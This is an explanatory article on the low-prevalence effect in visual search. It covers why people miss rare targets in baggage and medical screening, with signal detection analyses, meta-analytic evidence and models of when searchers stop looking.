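# The Low-Prevalence Effect: Why Rare Targets Are Missed in Screening and Review

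## The finding and the measures used to study it

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare than when it is common, even if it is no harder to see. Target prevalence is the share of cases that contain the target. A case may be a trial in an experiment, a suitcase on a conveyor belt, a medical scan or a decision that somebody has to check. The effect matters because the dangerous things people search for are often rare. Most suitcases hold no weapon and most mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) show no cancer, but somebody has to check them all.

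Researchers in radiology had raised the question earlier, but most later work starts from an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). Twelve people looked for tools in pictures made from semi-transparent grey photographs of objects. The photographs overlapped on a background of visual noise, somewhat like the contents of a suitcase in an X-ray image. Each picture held between 3 and 18 objects, and the observer had to say whether a tool was among them.

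The researchers then varied how often a tool was present. Each observer did 200 trials at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10%, and 2,000 at 1%. Observers missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10%, and 30% at 1%. False alarms were rare, at a rate of 0.03%.

The experiment needed 2,000 trials per person because the targets were rare. At 1% prevalence, those trials include only 20 tools, so one further miss moves a person's miss rate by five percentage points, and an observer whose true miss rate is 30% will quite often score 20% or 40% by luck. The group's miss rate is more reliable because it is based on 240 rare tools, of which the observers missed about 72. Other laboratories have found the same pattern many times. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe miss rates that rise from about 10% to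 30% or 40% when experimenters lower prevalence and change nothing else.

### A search trial, and why half the trials usually hold a target

In the laboratory search task used in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), each trial begins with a cross in the middle of the screen for half a second, and then 3, 6, 12 or 18 objects replace it. The objects are grey, slightly blurred photographs, each turned at random, and in this experiment they do not overlap. On some trials one of them is a tool (a hammer, a wrench, a saw), and all the others are distractors (toys, fruits and vegetables, clothing or birds). Observers search for as long as they like, then press one key for "present" or another for "absent". The display vanishes, and half a second later the next trial begins. Trials took less than three seconds on average, and people completed 1,400 of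 them in about 80 minutes.

The experimenter records the answer and the time it took. Varying the number of objects shows how the time grows with the size of the search. *Visual Search*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of an inefficient search for a letter T among Ls, where each additional letter adds to the time. But a single red symbol may stand out at once, no matter how many others surround it.

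Search experiments usually include a target on half the trials, partly for convenience. Some trials must have no target, or observers could answer "present" every time without looking. An even split lets the experimenter learn equally about performance with and without a target, which makes the best use of the observer's time. It also gives observers no reason to lean towards either answer before the display appears. Some tasks do have a target on every trial, but they ask something else, such as where the target is or which way a line inside it points. Researchers therefore came to use 50% as the baseline for comparison with lower prevalences, though it has no special status outside the laboratory.

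In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, a prevalence of 0.3% to 0.4% (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). At that rate, a radiologist would have to read between 5,000 and 6,700 mammograms to see 20 cancers, the number of targets each observer saw in the rarest condition of the 2005 study. Radiologists take months to read that many cases, so most experiments use students and other volunteers, who search for tools or letters instead of tumours. Even so, few experiments use prevalences as low as those in clinical screening. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected are between 2% and 5%.

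Screening work differs from laboratory search in more than prevalence. According to Fleck and Mitroff, a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray scan and reads fewer than 100 images a day, while an airport screener spends three to five seconds on a bag, which is much closer to the pace of laboratory search. Screeners also seldom learn that an answer was wrong, because a patient whose cancer the radiologist missed goes home. Older experiments on vigilance had already suggested that people overlook rare events, but those experiments used brief signals, whereas a screening image stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it.

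### Scoring the answers

Every trial with a yes-or-no answer ends in one of four ways:

| | Person answers "present" | Person answers "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Target is there | Hit | Miss |
| No target is there | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of targets that the person reports, and the miss rate is the share that the person misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty cases on which the person answers "present". Each rate is calculated within one row of the table, so prevalence does not enter into the calculation. Somebody who misses three targets out of ten has a miss rate of 30% whether the ten were among 20 cases or 1,000.

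Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is close to useless when targets are rare. If ten of 1,000 bags contain a knife, a screener who answers "absent" every time without looking at the screen is 99% accurate but misses all ten knives.

Accuracy can rise even when observers miss a larger share of the targets. At the 2005 miss rates, and ignoring the few false alarms, observers would miss 35 of the 500 tools (7%) in 1,000 trials at 50% prevalence and be right 96.5% of the time. In 1,000 trials at 1% prevalence, they would miss three of the ten tools (30%) and be right 99.7% of the time.

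The miss rate avoids this problem, but anyone can bring it to zero by answering "present" to everything. A higher miss rate might mean that a person has become worse at telling tools from toys, or only more reluctant to answer "present". Signal detection theory, a standard framework for such decisions, separates these possibilities by using the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together.

The theory supposes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. Empty cases give less on average and cases with a target give more, but both vary, and they overlap. Picture two bell curves of equal width along a line, with the curve for empty cases on the left and the curve for target cases on the right. The observer sets a cut-off somewhere on this line and answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks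 of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, counted from the point midway between the peaks. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% changes z about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

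The formulas for d′ and c follow from the positions of the two curves and the cut-off. The curve for empty cases peaks at −d′/2, the curve for target cases peaks at +d′/2, and the cut-off is at c. The hit rate is the proportion of the target curve above the cut-off, so z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of the empty-case curve above the cut-off, so z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′. Adding them gives −2c, so c is the sum of the two z-scores multiplied by −1/2.

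A c of zero means the person favors neither answer. A positive c means a conservative criterion, where the person demands more evidence before answering "present" and so misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms. A negative c means a liberal criterion, which has the opposite effects. Sensitivity here always means d′, whereas doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone and "specificity" for the correct-rejection rate.

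Ten of the observers in Fleck and Mitroff's study did the task in its ordinary form, with 200 trials at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Misses rose as prevalence fell, even though the experimenters announced the prevalence on the screen and warned people not to answer "absent" automatically. The last two columns are calculated from the group's average rates using the formulas above.

| Prevalence | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
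|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled, d′ stayed the same, and c more than doubled. By these measures, the observers could distinguish tools from other objects as well as before but had become much less willing to answer "present".

The steadiness of d′ is somewhat doubtful, though, because the false-alarm rates are based on only about seven, four and six false alarms from ten people combined. Four fewer in the 50% condition would have raised d′ there from 3.7 to 4.0, and the table would then show a loss of sensitivity for rare targets.

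Many observers in such experiments make no false alarms, which is a problem because z of zero is not a finite number. A common correction, which Caruso and colleagues also used, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. When one condition has many more empty trials than another, this correction can exaggerate a shift of criterion and hide a modest loss of sensitivity. For example, if an observer finds 90% of the tools and makes no false alarms in both a block with 100 empty trials and a block with 980, the substitute false-alarm rates are 0.5% and about 0.05%. The observer's calculated d′ is then about 0.7 higher and c about 0.35 higher in the block where targets are rare, even though the observed hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both blocks.

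The four-way scoring is also hard to apply to real images. A cervical smear slide may carry many thousands of cells, and a reader can correctly mark one abnormal cell, overlook another and mark a healthy one. Wolfe points out that this single "trial" contains a hit, a miss and a false alarm. Statisticians have developed versions of signal detection theory for such cases that use the number of false alarms instead of a proportion.

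### Proposed causes

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. One proposal is that searchers demand stronger evidence before they accept anything as a target. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) describes the laboratory effect as a change of criterion with d′ roughly constant. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after many empty displays people give up a search sooner than it takes, on average, to find a target. Fleck and Mitroff blamed hasty responses, in which the observer notices the target but has already pressed the key for "absent". People may also perceive rare targets less well to begin with, which the four experiments in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) examined with eye tracking and rapid streams of images. A more recent proposal is that people miss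 rare targets through inattention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence.

The values of d′ and c alone cannot distinguish between these causes, because they are calculated only from an observer's answers, not from how the observer reached them. For example, an observer might start with the hit rate of 90% and the false-alarm rate of 0.7% in the top row of the table, then begin to stop searching early. The observer now never sees some of the tools, and the hit rate falls to 70%. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, d′ drops from 3.7 to 3.0 and c rises from 0.6 to 1.0. The observer appears both less sensitive and more conservative, even though they judge each object they look at exactly as before.

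## Whether searchers lose sensitivity or demand more evidence

In signal detection theory, searchers who miss more targets when targets are rare may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. Either change would increase misses, but the two would affect false alarms differently.

If searchers lose sensitivity, misses rise but false alarms do not fall. The curve for target cases moves left, towards the curve for empty cases. If searchers leave their cut-off where it was, more of the target curve lies below it, so they miss more targets, but their false-alarm rate stays the same because the curve for empty cases has not moved. If they lower the cut-off to keep it the same distance from the midpoint between the curves, false alarms rise too.

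A stricter criterion raises misses and lowers false alarms. Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suggest thinking of this as a narrower definition of the target, so searchers no longer accept some objects they would have counted as tools.

Searchers can lose sensitivity and demand more evidence at the same time. If they demand enough extra evidence, their false alarms will fall even if they have lost some sensitivity. A fall in false alarms is therefore evidence that searchers have become stricter, but only a calculation of d′ can suggest whether they have also lost sensitivity.

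### A worked example

The ten observers in Fleck and Mitroff's study who could not go back and correct an answer had a d′ of about 3.7 at every prevalence. With their hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 0.70% at 50% prevalence, the formulas give:

z(0.90) = 1.282 and z(0.0070) = −2.457

d′ = 1.282 − (−2.457) = 3.74

c = −½ × [1.282 + (−2.457)] = 0.59

At 2% prevalence, their hit rate was 69% and their false-alarm rate 0.06%:

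z(0.69) = 0.496 and z(0.0006) = −3.239

d′ = 0.496 − (−3.239) = 3.73

c = −½ × [0.496 + (−3.239)] = 1.37

One can also work backward from the 31% miss rate to the number of false alarms each explanation predicts. At 2% prevalence, each observer saw 980 empty displays, so the group saw 9,800.

| Explanation of the 31% miss rate | d′ | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 9,800 empty displays |
|---|---|---|---|
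| Lower sensitivity, cut-off stays where it was | 2.95 | 0.70% | 69 |
| Lower sensitivity, c stays at 0.59 | 2.17 | 4.7% | about 460 |
| Stricter criterion, sensitivity unchanged | 3.74 | 0.06% | 6 |
| What the observers did | 3.73 | 0.06% | 6 |

The gap between 69 and 6 false alarms is hard to attribute to chance, even though the 50% block produced few false alarms. If the observers' true false-alarm rate at 50% prevalence had been only 0.3%, an unchanged criterion would still have produced about 29 false alarms in the rare block. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a stricter criterion than for sensitivity staying exactly the same.

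Calculating d′ from group averages is also an approximation, because z stretches the extremes of the scale. Suppose one observer has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and another has rates of 81% and 1.3%. Their average rates, 90% and 0.70%, give a d′ of 3.74, but the average of their individual d′ values is 4.26. The error grows as observers differ more from one another. If they differed more in one block than in the other, the group's d′ could stay the same while the typical observer's changed, or the reverse.

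Peltier and Becker tested 141 people on a much harder task in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). Observers found 58% of the targets at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10%, while false alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. Applying the same formulas, again to group averages, gives a d′ of about 2.3 at 50% prevalence and 2.4 at 10%, with c rising from about 0.9 to 1.5.

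### The pooled evidence

Caruso and colleagues screened 1,948 articles for search experiments that compared a low prevalence, between 1% and 30%, with a medium one, between 40% and 60%. They found 62 such comparisons in 29 publications. For each comparison, they calculated the differences in d′ and c between the two prevalences and expressed them as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. For example, if a group's criteria have a standard deviation of 0.3, a g of 1.8 means the average criterion differs by 0.54. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative g for the criterion means people were stricter when targets were rare.

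| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average effect. The prediction interval is wider because it gives the likely range of the effect in a new study, and effects vary between experiments by more than chance. A new experiment will therefore probably find a stricter criterion at low prevalence, though perhaps only slightly stricter, and could find either higher or lower sensitivity.

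The estimated average effect on sensitivity is a small loss at low prevalence. It is not significantly different from zero (p = .27), but the confidence interval includes losses of up to 0.37 standard deviations. The data may also understate the loss, because the 1/(2N) correction can inflate d′ in the low-prevalence block, which has more empty trials. Even so, the criterion effect is several times larger than the largest average loss in that interval.

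Some experiments do find a loss of sensitivity. Miyazaki reports in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (2015) that sensitivity was lower at low and middle prevalence than at high prevalence. The change was extremely small compared with the change in criterion, and Miyazaki still attributes the prevalence effect mainly to the criterion.

#### What makes the shift larger

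Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger in experiments with trial-level feedback, which tells people after every trial whether they were right, than in experiments without it (b = −0.97, 95% CI −1.86 to −0.08). Feedback may amplify the shift by showing people how rare targets are. But people can become stricter without feedback, as Fleck and Mitroff's observers did when they were only told the prevalence.

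Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback at the end of a block (b = 0.14), but all six estimates for that kind of feedback came from one publication.

The shift was also larger when the two prevalences were further apart. Each additional percentage point between them added 0.054 to the shift (95% CI 0.013 to 0.096), so a 48-point gap would produce a shift about half a standard deviation larger than a 38-point gap. This suggests that people adjust gradually rather than switching to a special way of searching when targets are rare. The type of image, the time limit and whether the observers were professionals made no reliable difference. Wolfe also compared volunteers with radiologists and found that both groups missed more targets and made fewer false alarms at low prevalence.

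These comparisons are weaker evidence than the average shift itself. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such analyses and found two significant results, when about one would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Feedback was the main question they set out to answer, which makes a fluke less likely, but the confidence interval for its effect almost reaches zero. Experiments with feedback may also differ from those without it in other ways, because the two sets were not designed to be comparable.

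#### Weaknesses of the meta-analysis

Small studies tended to report larger criterion shifts than large studies, and a test of this asymmetry was significant (p = .013). Small studies are less precise, so their results should vary more, but they should still fall evenly on both sides of the average. One possible reason for the asymmetry is that researchers did not publish small studies with weak results, which would make the average shift look larger than it is. Caruso and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work in English, so their analysis could not have included unpublished studies.

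They think that real differences between experiments are a more likely cause, and add that unpublished null results would be unlikely to overturn such a large effect. There is also reason to be cautious about the test, because the standard error of g grows with the size of g, so studies with very large shifts look less precise even when every study is published. The direction of the effect therefore seems secure, but −1.80 could overstate its size.

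Another problem is that Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met the criteria for inclusion, because the original papers did not report enough and the data were often unavailable. Most of the low-prevalence conditions lie between 2% and 5%, so the roughly straight-line relation between prevalence gap and criterion shift is uncertain for targets that appear on fewer than 1% of trials, or on 15% or 20%.

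Todd Horowitz, a co-author of the 2005 experiment, published an earlier meta-analysis of 37 effects from 13 publications in 2017 and also concluded that prevalence changes the criterion but not sensitivity. The two analyses are not independent, however, because seven of his 13 publications are also among the 29 in the newer one.

Horowitz found a smaller shift in searches of simulated baggage than in searches for simple shapes, whereas Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of image. Their analysis of shapes had too little data to be trustworthy, so it does not refute his result. However, Horowitz did not describe any adjustment for several effects coming from the same publication. Treating related results as independent makes a difference between groups of studies look more certain than it is.

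### The case for a perceptual loss

Most of this evidence comes from comparing blocks of trials in which targets are common with blocks in which they are rare. In a rare block, people may also miss targets because they get bored, fall into the habit of pressing "absent" or stop searching early. Hout and colleagues designed the four experiments in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* to control for such causes. People looked for teddy bears and butterflies at the same time. One kind of target appeared often and the other seldom, but half of all trials contained a target. Chan and Chan explain in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) that tiredness, slips of the finger and early stopping should affect both kinds of target, and so should not make people miss one kind more than the other.

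Searchers still missed the rare kind more often, including when the images appeared in a rapid stream and people could answer only at the end, so they couldn't stop searching early. In ordinary searches, eye tracking showed that people directed their eyes to common targets more efficiently and recognized them faster. Even when they looked directly at a rare target, they failed to report it 12% to 34% of the time.

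Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) used a similar design in *Perceptual failures in the selection and identification of low-prevalence targets*, with one target on 45% of trials and another on 5%. They distinguished selecting an object to look at from identifying it once the eyes are on it, and concluded that rarity mainly interferes with identification. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Visual Confirmation Bias and the Low-Prevalence Effect* (2018), Walenchok studied searches in which people favored objects of a color they had seen in a cue. People often missed rare targets whether or not the targets had that color. He concluded that the cue affects where people look, while rarity affects whether they perceive what is there.

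Together these experiments are good evidence that early stopping and hasty answers do not cause all the misses, but weaker evidence that people lose sensitivity. Hout and colleagues contrasted failures of perception with stopping early and pressing the wrong key, not with a stricter criterion. A person who looks straight at a butterfly and does not report it may have received weak evidence, or may have received ordinary evidence and demanded more. Factors other than prevalence also make people overlook targets they have looked at. The conference abstract *Fixated but Failed to See* reports that people miss 2% to 34% of such targets across studies, depending on how conspicuous and how specific the target is as well as on its prevalence.

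False alarms could separate the two explanations, but when people have a single key for "present", experimenters can't tell whether a false alarm was a mistaken bear or a mistaken butterfly. Suppose people find 90% of the common targets and 70% of the rare ones, and make false alarms on 1% of empty trials. Using the same false-alarm rate for both gives a d′ of 3.6 for common targets and 2.9 for rare ones. The whole difference then appears as lower sensitivity, even if people only became stricter about the rare kind. Caruso and colleagues included multiple-target experiments only if each target had its own response key, and their 29 publications include neither Hout's nor Godwin's experiments. If people had to say which kind of target they had seen, experimenters could count the false alarms for each kind and calculate d′ separately.

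People searching for both bears and butterflies may also prepare better for the kind that appears more often, at the expense of the other. An ordinary low-prevalence block has only one kind of target, so a perceptual loss found in the mixed design may be smaller there or absent.

### What a stable d′ leaves open

The d′ in the worked example treats each trial as one judgement, but searchers make a judgement about each object they look at. Suppose a display contains 12 objects, and at 50% prevalence observers look at all 12 and judge each one separately. A false-alarm rate of 0.70% per display is then about 0.06% per object, which with a hit rate of 90% gives a d′ of 4.53 for a single object.

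Several kinds of behavior could produce the 31% miss rate and the false-alarm rate of 0.06% per display at 2% prevalence. The table assumes that a target is equally likely to be any of the 12 objects.

| Objects the observer looks at, out of 12 | Hit rate for a target the observer looks at | d′ for a single object |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69% | 4.39 |
| 11 | 75% | 4.55 |
| 9 | 92% | 5.23 |

The d′ for the whole trial is 3.73 in every row, but an observer who looks at all 12 objects has become slightly worse at judging them. One who looks at 11 judges them about as well as before, and one who looks at only nine judges those nine better than before and misses tools mostly by not looking at them. A stable trial d′ therefore does not show that observers still judge each object as well or look at as many objects.

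The formulas also assume that the curves for empty and target cases have the same width, but the target curve may be wider because some tools are obvious and others are easy to overlook. Suppose it is two-thirds wider. If the observers in the worked example had kept the same sensitivity and only moved their cut-off until false alarms fell to 0.06%, they would have missed about 21% of the tools, and the equal-width formula would have given a d′ of 4.05. They actually missed 31%. On this assumption, their sensitivity fell even though d′ stayed steady at 3.73, and some of the misses came from poorer judgement or from objects they never looked at.

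Early stopping lowers the calculated d′ for a trial, while a target curve wider than the non-target curve raises it when people become stricter. Response times and eye movements can help separate these effects because they show how long people search and what they look at. For this reason, Wolfe and Van Wert's model of the low-prevalence effect has two separate thresholds, one for the evidence a searcher needs to accept an object as a target and one for when to give up looking.

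## How searchers decide to stop looking

A searcher who finds the target can answer "present" and stop. Answering "absent" is harder because nothing in the display shows when they have looked enough. They need a rule for stopping, and a rule that stops them too soon causes misses.

The simplest rule is to check every object and answer "absent" after rejecting the last one. Someone who checked 12 objects one at a time, without repeats, would look at 6.5 on average to find a target, and at all 12 when there was none. Each extra object would then add twice as much time to "absent" searches as to "present" ones. Wolfe (2021) reports that the ratio is often above two, though usually below three. In his account, people remember only the last four to six objects they rejected, so they recheck some of the others and take longer to cover the display. With so little memory, they cannot know when they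 have checked everything. In ordinary scenes, it is also unclear what they would need to check. Wolfe, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing it up*, point out that nobody looking for a coffee mug at a picnic examines every leaf on the trees.

### A threshold that moves after each answer

Chun and Wolfe proposed in 1996 that people learn how long to search from their own answers. In their model, a quick first look at the whole display gives each object an activation, a score that depends partly on how much the object resembles the target. The searcher then examines objects one at a time, from the highest score down, and answers "absent" when no object scoring above a threshold remains.

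After a correct "absent" response, the activation threshold rises a little, so fewer objects qualify for inspection and the next search ends sooner. After a miss, the threshold falls and the next search takes longer. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) report in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* that response times fit this account. "Absent" responses speed up gradually over a run of correct ones and slow down sharply after a miss.

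The sizes of the two adjustments determine how many targets the searcher misses. Wolfe's 2021 simulation, the sixth version of the Guided Search model, adjusts the quitting threshold directly. A correct "absent" response lowers the threshold by one step, and a miss raises it by 12.5 steps (1 divided by 0.08) to keep misses at about 8%.

Suppose a person does 100 trials at 50% prevalence and misses 8% of the targets. Each of the 50 empty displays lowers the threshold by one step, and each of the four misses raises it by 12.5, so it ends where it started. If prevalence drops to 10% and the miss rate stays the same, the 90 empty displays lower the threshold by 90 steps, while the expected 0.8 misses raise it by only ten. The threshold falls by 80 steps, so the person searches for less time and misses a larger share of the targets. The threshold stops falling only when misses are frequent enough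 to offset the empty displays.

With prevalence p and an upward step of U, and ignoring false alarms, the miss rate at the balance point is (1 − p) / (p × U). At 10% prevalence this gives 72%, far more than people miss. At 1% there is no balance point, because the downward steps from 99 empty displays exceed the upward step from one missed target, and the searcher would eventually answer "absent" almost immediately. Wolfe's simulation avoids this by dividing the upward step by twice the prevalence, so a miss at 10% prevalence counts for 62.5 steps. The table compares both versions of the rule with the 2005 tool search.

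| Prevalence | Misses with a fixed upward step | Misses with Wolfe's adjusted step | Misses in the 2005 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| 10% | 72% | 14% | 16% |
| 1% | No balance | 16% | 30% |

The adjusted rule predicts misses well at 10% prevalence but only about half of the observed misses at 1%, which is below the 10% to 90% range that Wolfe simulated. It also assumes that the searcher already has some idea how rare the targets are.

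### Two decisions in one search

People also miss targets that they have looked at, so a stopping rule can explain only some of the misses. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, therefore proposed a model in which a search consists of many small decisions:

1. The searcher selects an object.
2. Evidence about the object builds up until the searcher accepts it as the target or rejects it.
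3. If the searcher accepts it, they answer "present" and the trial ends.
4. If they reject it, a quitting signal grows. When the signal reaches the quitting threshold, they answer "absent". Otherwise they select another object.

Prevalence affects the criterion in step 2 and the quitting threshold in step 4. The Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real* phrases these two decisions as "Is it a target?" and "Should I quit?"

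Wolfe's simulation adjusts the criterion in much the same way as the quitting threshold. Each hit makes it slightly more liberal, and each false alarm makes it more conservative by a step 16 times as large. When targets are rare, there are few hits to make the criterion more liberal again. If the two kinds of step balance, and the miss rates are those in the table (8% at 50% prevalence and 14% at 10%), false alarms settle at about 6% of empty displays at 50% prevalence and 0.6% at 10%. Those rates are higher than in most of the experiments described so far, but they change in the right direction as prevalence falls.

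The chance of a miss then depends on whether the searcher reaches the target and whether they accept it:

miss rate = 1 − P(target inspected) × P(accepted if inspected)

The numbers below are hypothetical.

| | Target inspected | Accepted if inspected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common targets | 0.90 | 0.97 | 13% |
| Rare targets, searcher only quits sooner | 0.80 | 0.97 | 22% |
| Rare targets, searcher is only stricter | 0.90 | 0.875 | 21% |
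| Rare targets, both changes | 0.80 | 0.875 | 30% |

Quitting sooner and using a stricter criterion have almost the same effect on misses here, but not on false alarms. A person who inspects 80% of the objects instead of 90% has about 11% fewer chances to mistake a distractor for a target, so false alarms should fall by about 11%. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, false alarms fell by more than 90% when prevalence dropped from 50% to 2%. Early quitting cannot explain a fall that large, but a stricter criterion can.

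#### Very common targets, and prevalence that rises and falls

Wolfe and Van Wert tested the model against a simpler explanation, that people miss rare targets because pressing "absent" over and over leads them to press it too fast. If so, people should also press "present" too fast when nearly every display has a target.

Raising prevalence to 98% in a search of simulated baggage increased false alarms, as the simpler explanation predicts. But the frequent "present" answers did not get faster, and the rare "absent" answers became much slower. In Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, Wolfe compared this to picking berries, where people who know there are berries keep looking until they find them.

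In the model, a correct "absent" answer lowers the quitting threshold and a miss raises it. At 98% prevalence, correct "absent" answers are rare, so the threshold rises and searchers take longer to answer "absent." The speed of "present" answers depends mostly on how soon the searcher reaches the target, which a higher threshold does not change.

In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence as a sine wave over 1,000 trials, so targets gradually became rarer and then more common again. The criterion and the time to answer "absent" followed the wave, but d′ and the time to answer "present" did not. Tiredness and practice are unlikely explanations, since they usually build up in one direction over a session. However, prevalence moved the criterion and the quitting threshold together in both experiments, so the case for treating them as separate settings rests on their different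 effects on errors and response times.

### Eye movements and guesses

Eye tracking can show whether a searcher ever looked at the target they missed. Peltier and Becker used it at 10% prevalence and found that searchers had never inspected the target in 76% of misses, and had inspected it but failed to report it in the other 24% (summarized in Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*). If searchers missed half the targets, for example, they would fail to inspect 38% of all targets and reject another 12% after looking. In the formula, the chance of inspecting a target would then be 0.62, and the chance of accepting it once inspected would be about 0.81.

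The 76% is a share of all misses at low prevalence, including those people would have made anyway with common targets, so it does not mean that early quitting causes 76% of the low-prevalence effect. Calculating early quitting's share of the effect would require the same breakdown at 50% prevalence.

Researchers can use the time people spend looking at each object to study their criterion for judging it, separately from their decision to quit. If a searcher needs less evidence to dismiss something as a distractor, and evidence builds up at the same rate, their eyes should leave it sooner. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious cite Peltier and Becker's work for this use of viewing times.

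The model has another gap, because it assumes anyone who gives up answers "absent". In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could click on the target or, if they had not seen it, press a button for "present". They used the button more often when the search was difficult and when targets were common.

Peltier and Becker then tested how such guesses depend on what a person has already checked. They asked 40 students to look for a T among 24 L-like shapes at 10%, 50% or 90% prevalence. On two-thirds of trials, the display vanished after the student's eyes had stopped on five or ten points, and the student had to answer. False alarms rose with prevalence and fell when students had longer to look.

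This is a sensible way to guess. Suppose a person has checked five of the 24 objects, found nothing, and never overlooks a target they check. The probability that the target is among the other 19 is still 88% at 90% prevalence, compared with 8% at 10% prevalence. Peltier and Becker compared the students' guesses with the simpler probability that a target was present and unchecked, which is 71% at 90% prevalence in this example. The students guessed "present" less often than even this simpler probability predicted.

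Peltier and Becker acknowledge that cutting off a search may make people guess more, but they found a similar pattern on trials that students ended themselves. Students made false alarms on 1.3% of these trials when there was no limit on looking, and on 7.5% when they answered before a five-point limit, usually after looking at only two or three points. If they had been mistaking distractors for targets, looking at more objects should have produced more false alarms.

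Some of the fall in false alarms at low prevalence may come from people guessing less often rather than judging each object more strictly. A continuous display, which has no separate trials, is one way to check this. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan found no effect of target frequency on false alarms in such a display. They suggest that people base these guesses on how many trials have had a target, so such guesses may be much less common without separate trials.

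### Stopping without being told about misses

Chun and Wolfe's account requires people to find out when they have missed something, which they seldom do outside the laboratory.

Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious suggested that people may decide when to stop looking based on how long it usually takes to find a target, which they can learn without feedback. To test this, they needed to change that time without making the target look different. They showed people 24 small, dim red rings, each with a gap, and asked them to find one with its gap at the top. No trial began with a target. On target trials, the computer waited two or four seconds and then turned every ring into a target during an eye movement, when people do not notice such changes. During the next eye movement, it changed back every ring except the one the person had just been looking at.

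The first experiment had 38 participants, targets on half the trials and no feedback. People found targets about 1.85 seconds sooner in the two-second block than in the four-second block. On trials with no target, they also gave up about 0.65 seconds sooner, even though those displays were the same in both blocks. Across the experiments, faster discovery also reduced the number of rings people inspected before answering "absent". The 0.65-second difference was only just significant (p = .04) and about a third as large as the change in finding time, so finding time is probably one of several influences on when people stop looking.

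A quitting rule based on how long targets take to find is unlikely to explain the low-prevalence effect by itself. In Wolfe and Van Wert's second experiment, finding times stayed the same as prevalence changed, so a searcher who relied only on them would quit at the same point whether targets were common or rare.

Wolfe, Hong and colleagues questioned whether people need many trials to learn when to stop. In their first experiment, 36 people did four kinds of search, first in separate blocks of 100 trials and then in a random mixture of 400. If people have to adjust their quitting threshold to each task, constant switching should make it harder to know when to stop. But the participants' "absent" answers were no worse in the mixture, and in the three harder searches they were faster, probably because of practice. Four further experiments also found no qualitative difference between mixed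 and separate searches. *Uh oh*, an abstract on mixed and blocked searches, concludes that standard accounts of how people end a search may be wrong.

People may start with a reasonable quitting threshold and adjust it with experience. Wolfe, Hong and colleagues cite work by Mazor and Fleming, who studied the first four trials of a large group. When the target was a red dot, people needed no practice to reject a display of only blue dots, but in harder searches they quit faster as they gained experience. The mixed experiments are weaker evidence about prevalence, because half the trials in the first one had a target. They show that people can choose a starting threshold without a long run of similar trials, but not what happens to it once targets become rare.

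### Other stopping rules, and searches that never stop

Another possibility is that people give up when a mental timer runs out, however the search is going. But people often find a target later than they typically answer "absent". If the timer ran independently of the search, it would run out before the person reached the target on about half of such trials, so misses would be about as common as late hits. In fact, people make many late hits and few misses.

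In *Competitive guided search*, Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues (2013) proposed a rule without this problem. At each step, the objects in the display compete for the searcher's attention with a "quit unit". If the quit unit wins, the search ends with the answer "absent". Conspicuous objects suppress the quit unit at first, but as the searcher rejects more objects, the suppression weakens and the quit unit grows stronger, so the probability of quitting rises with each step.

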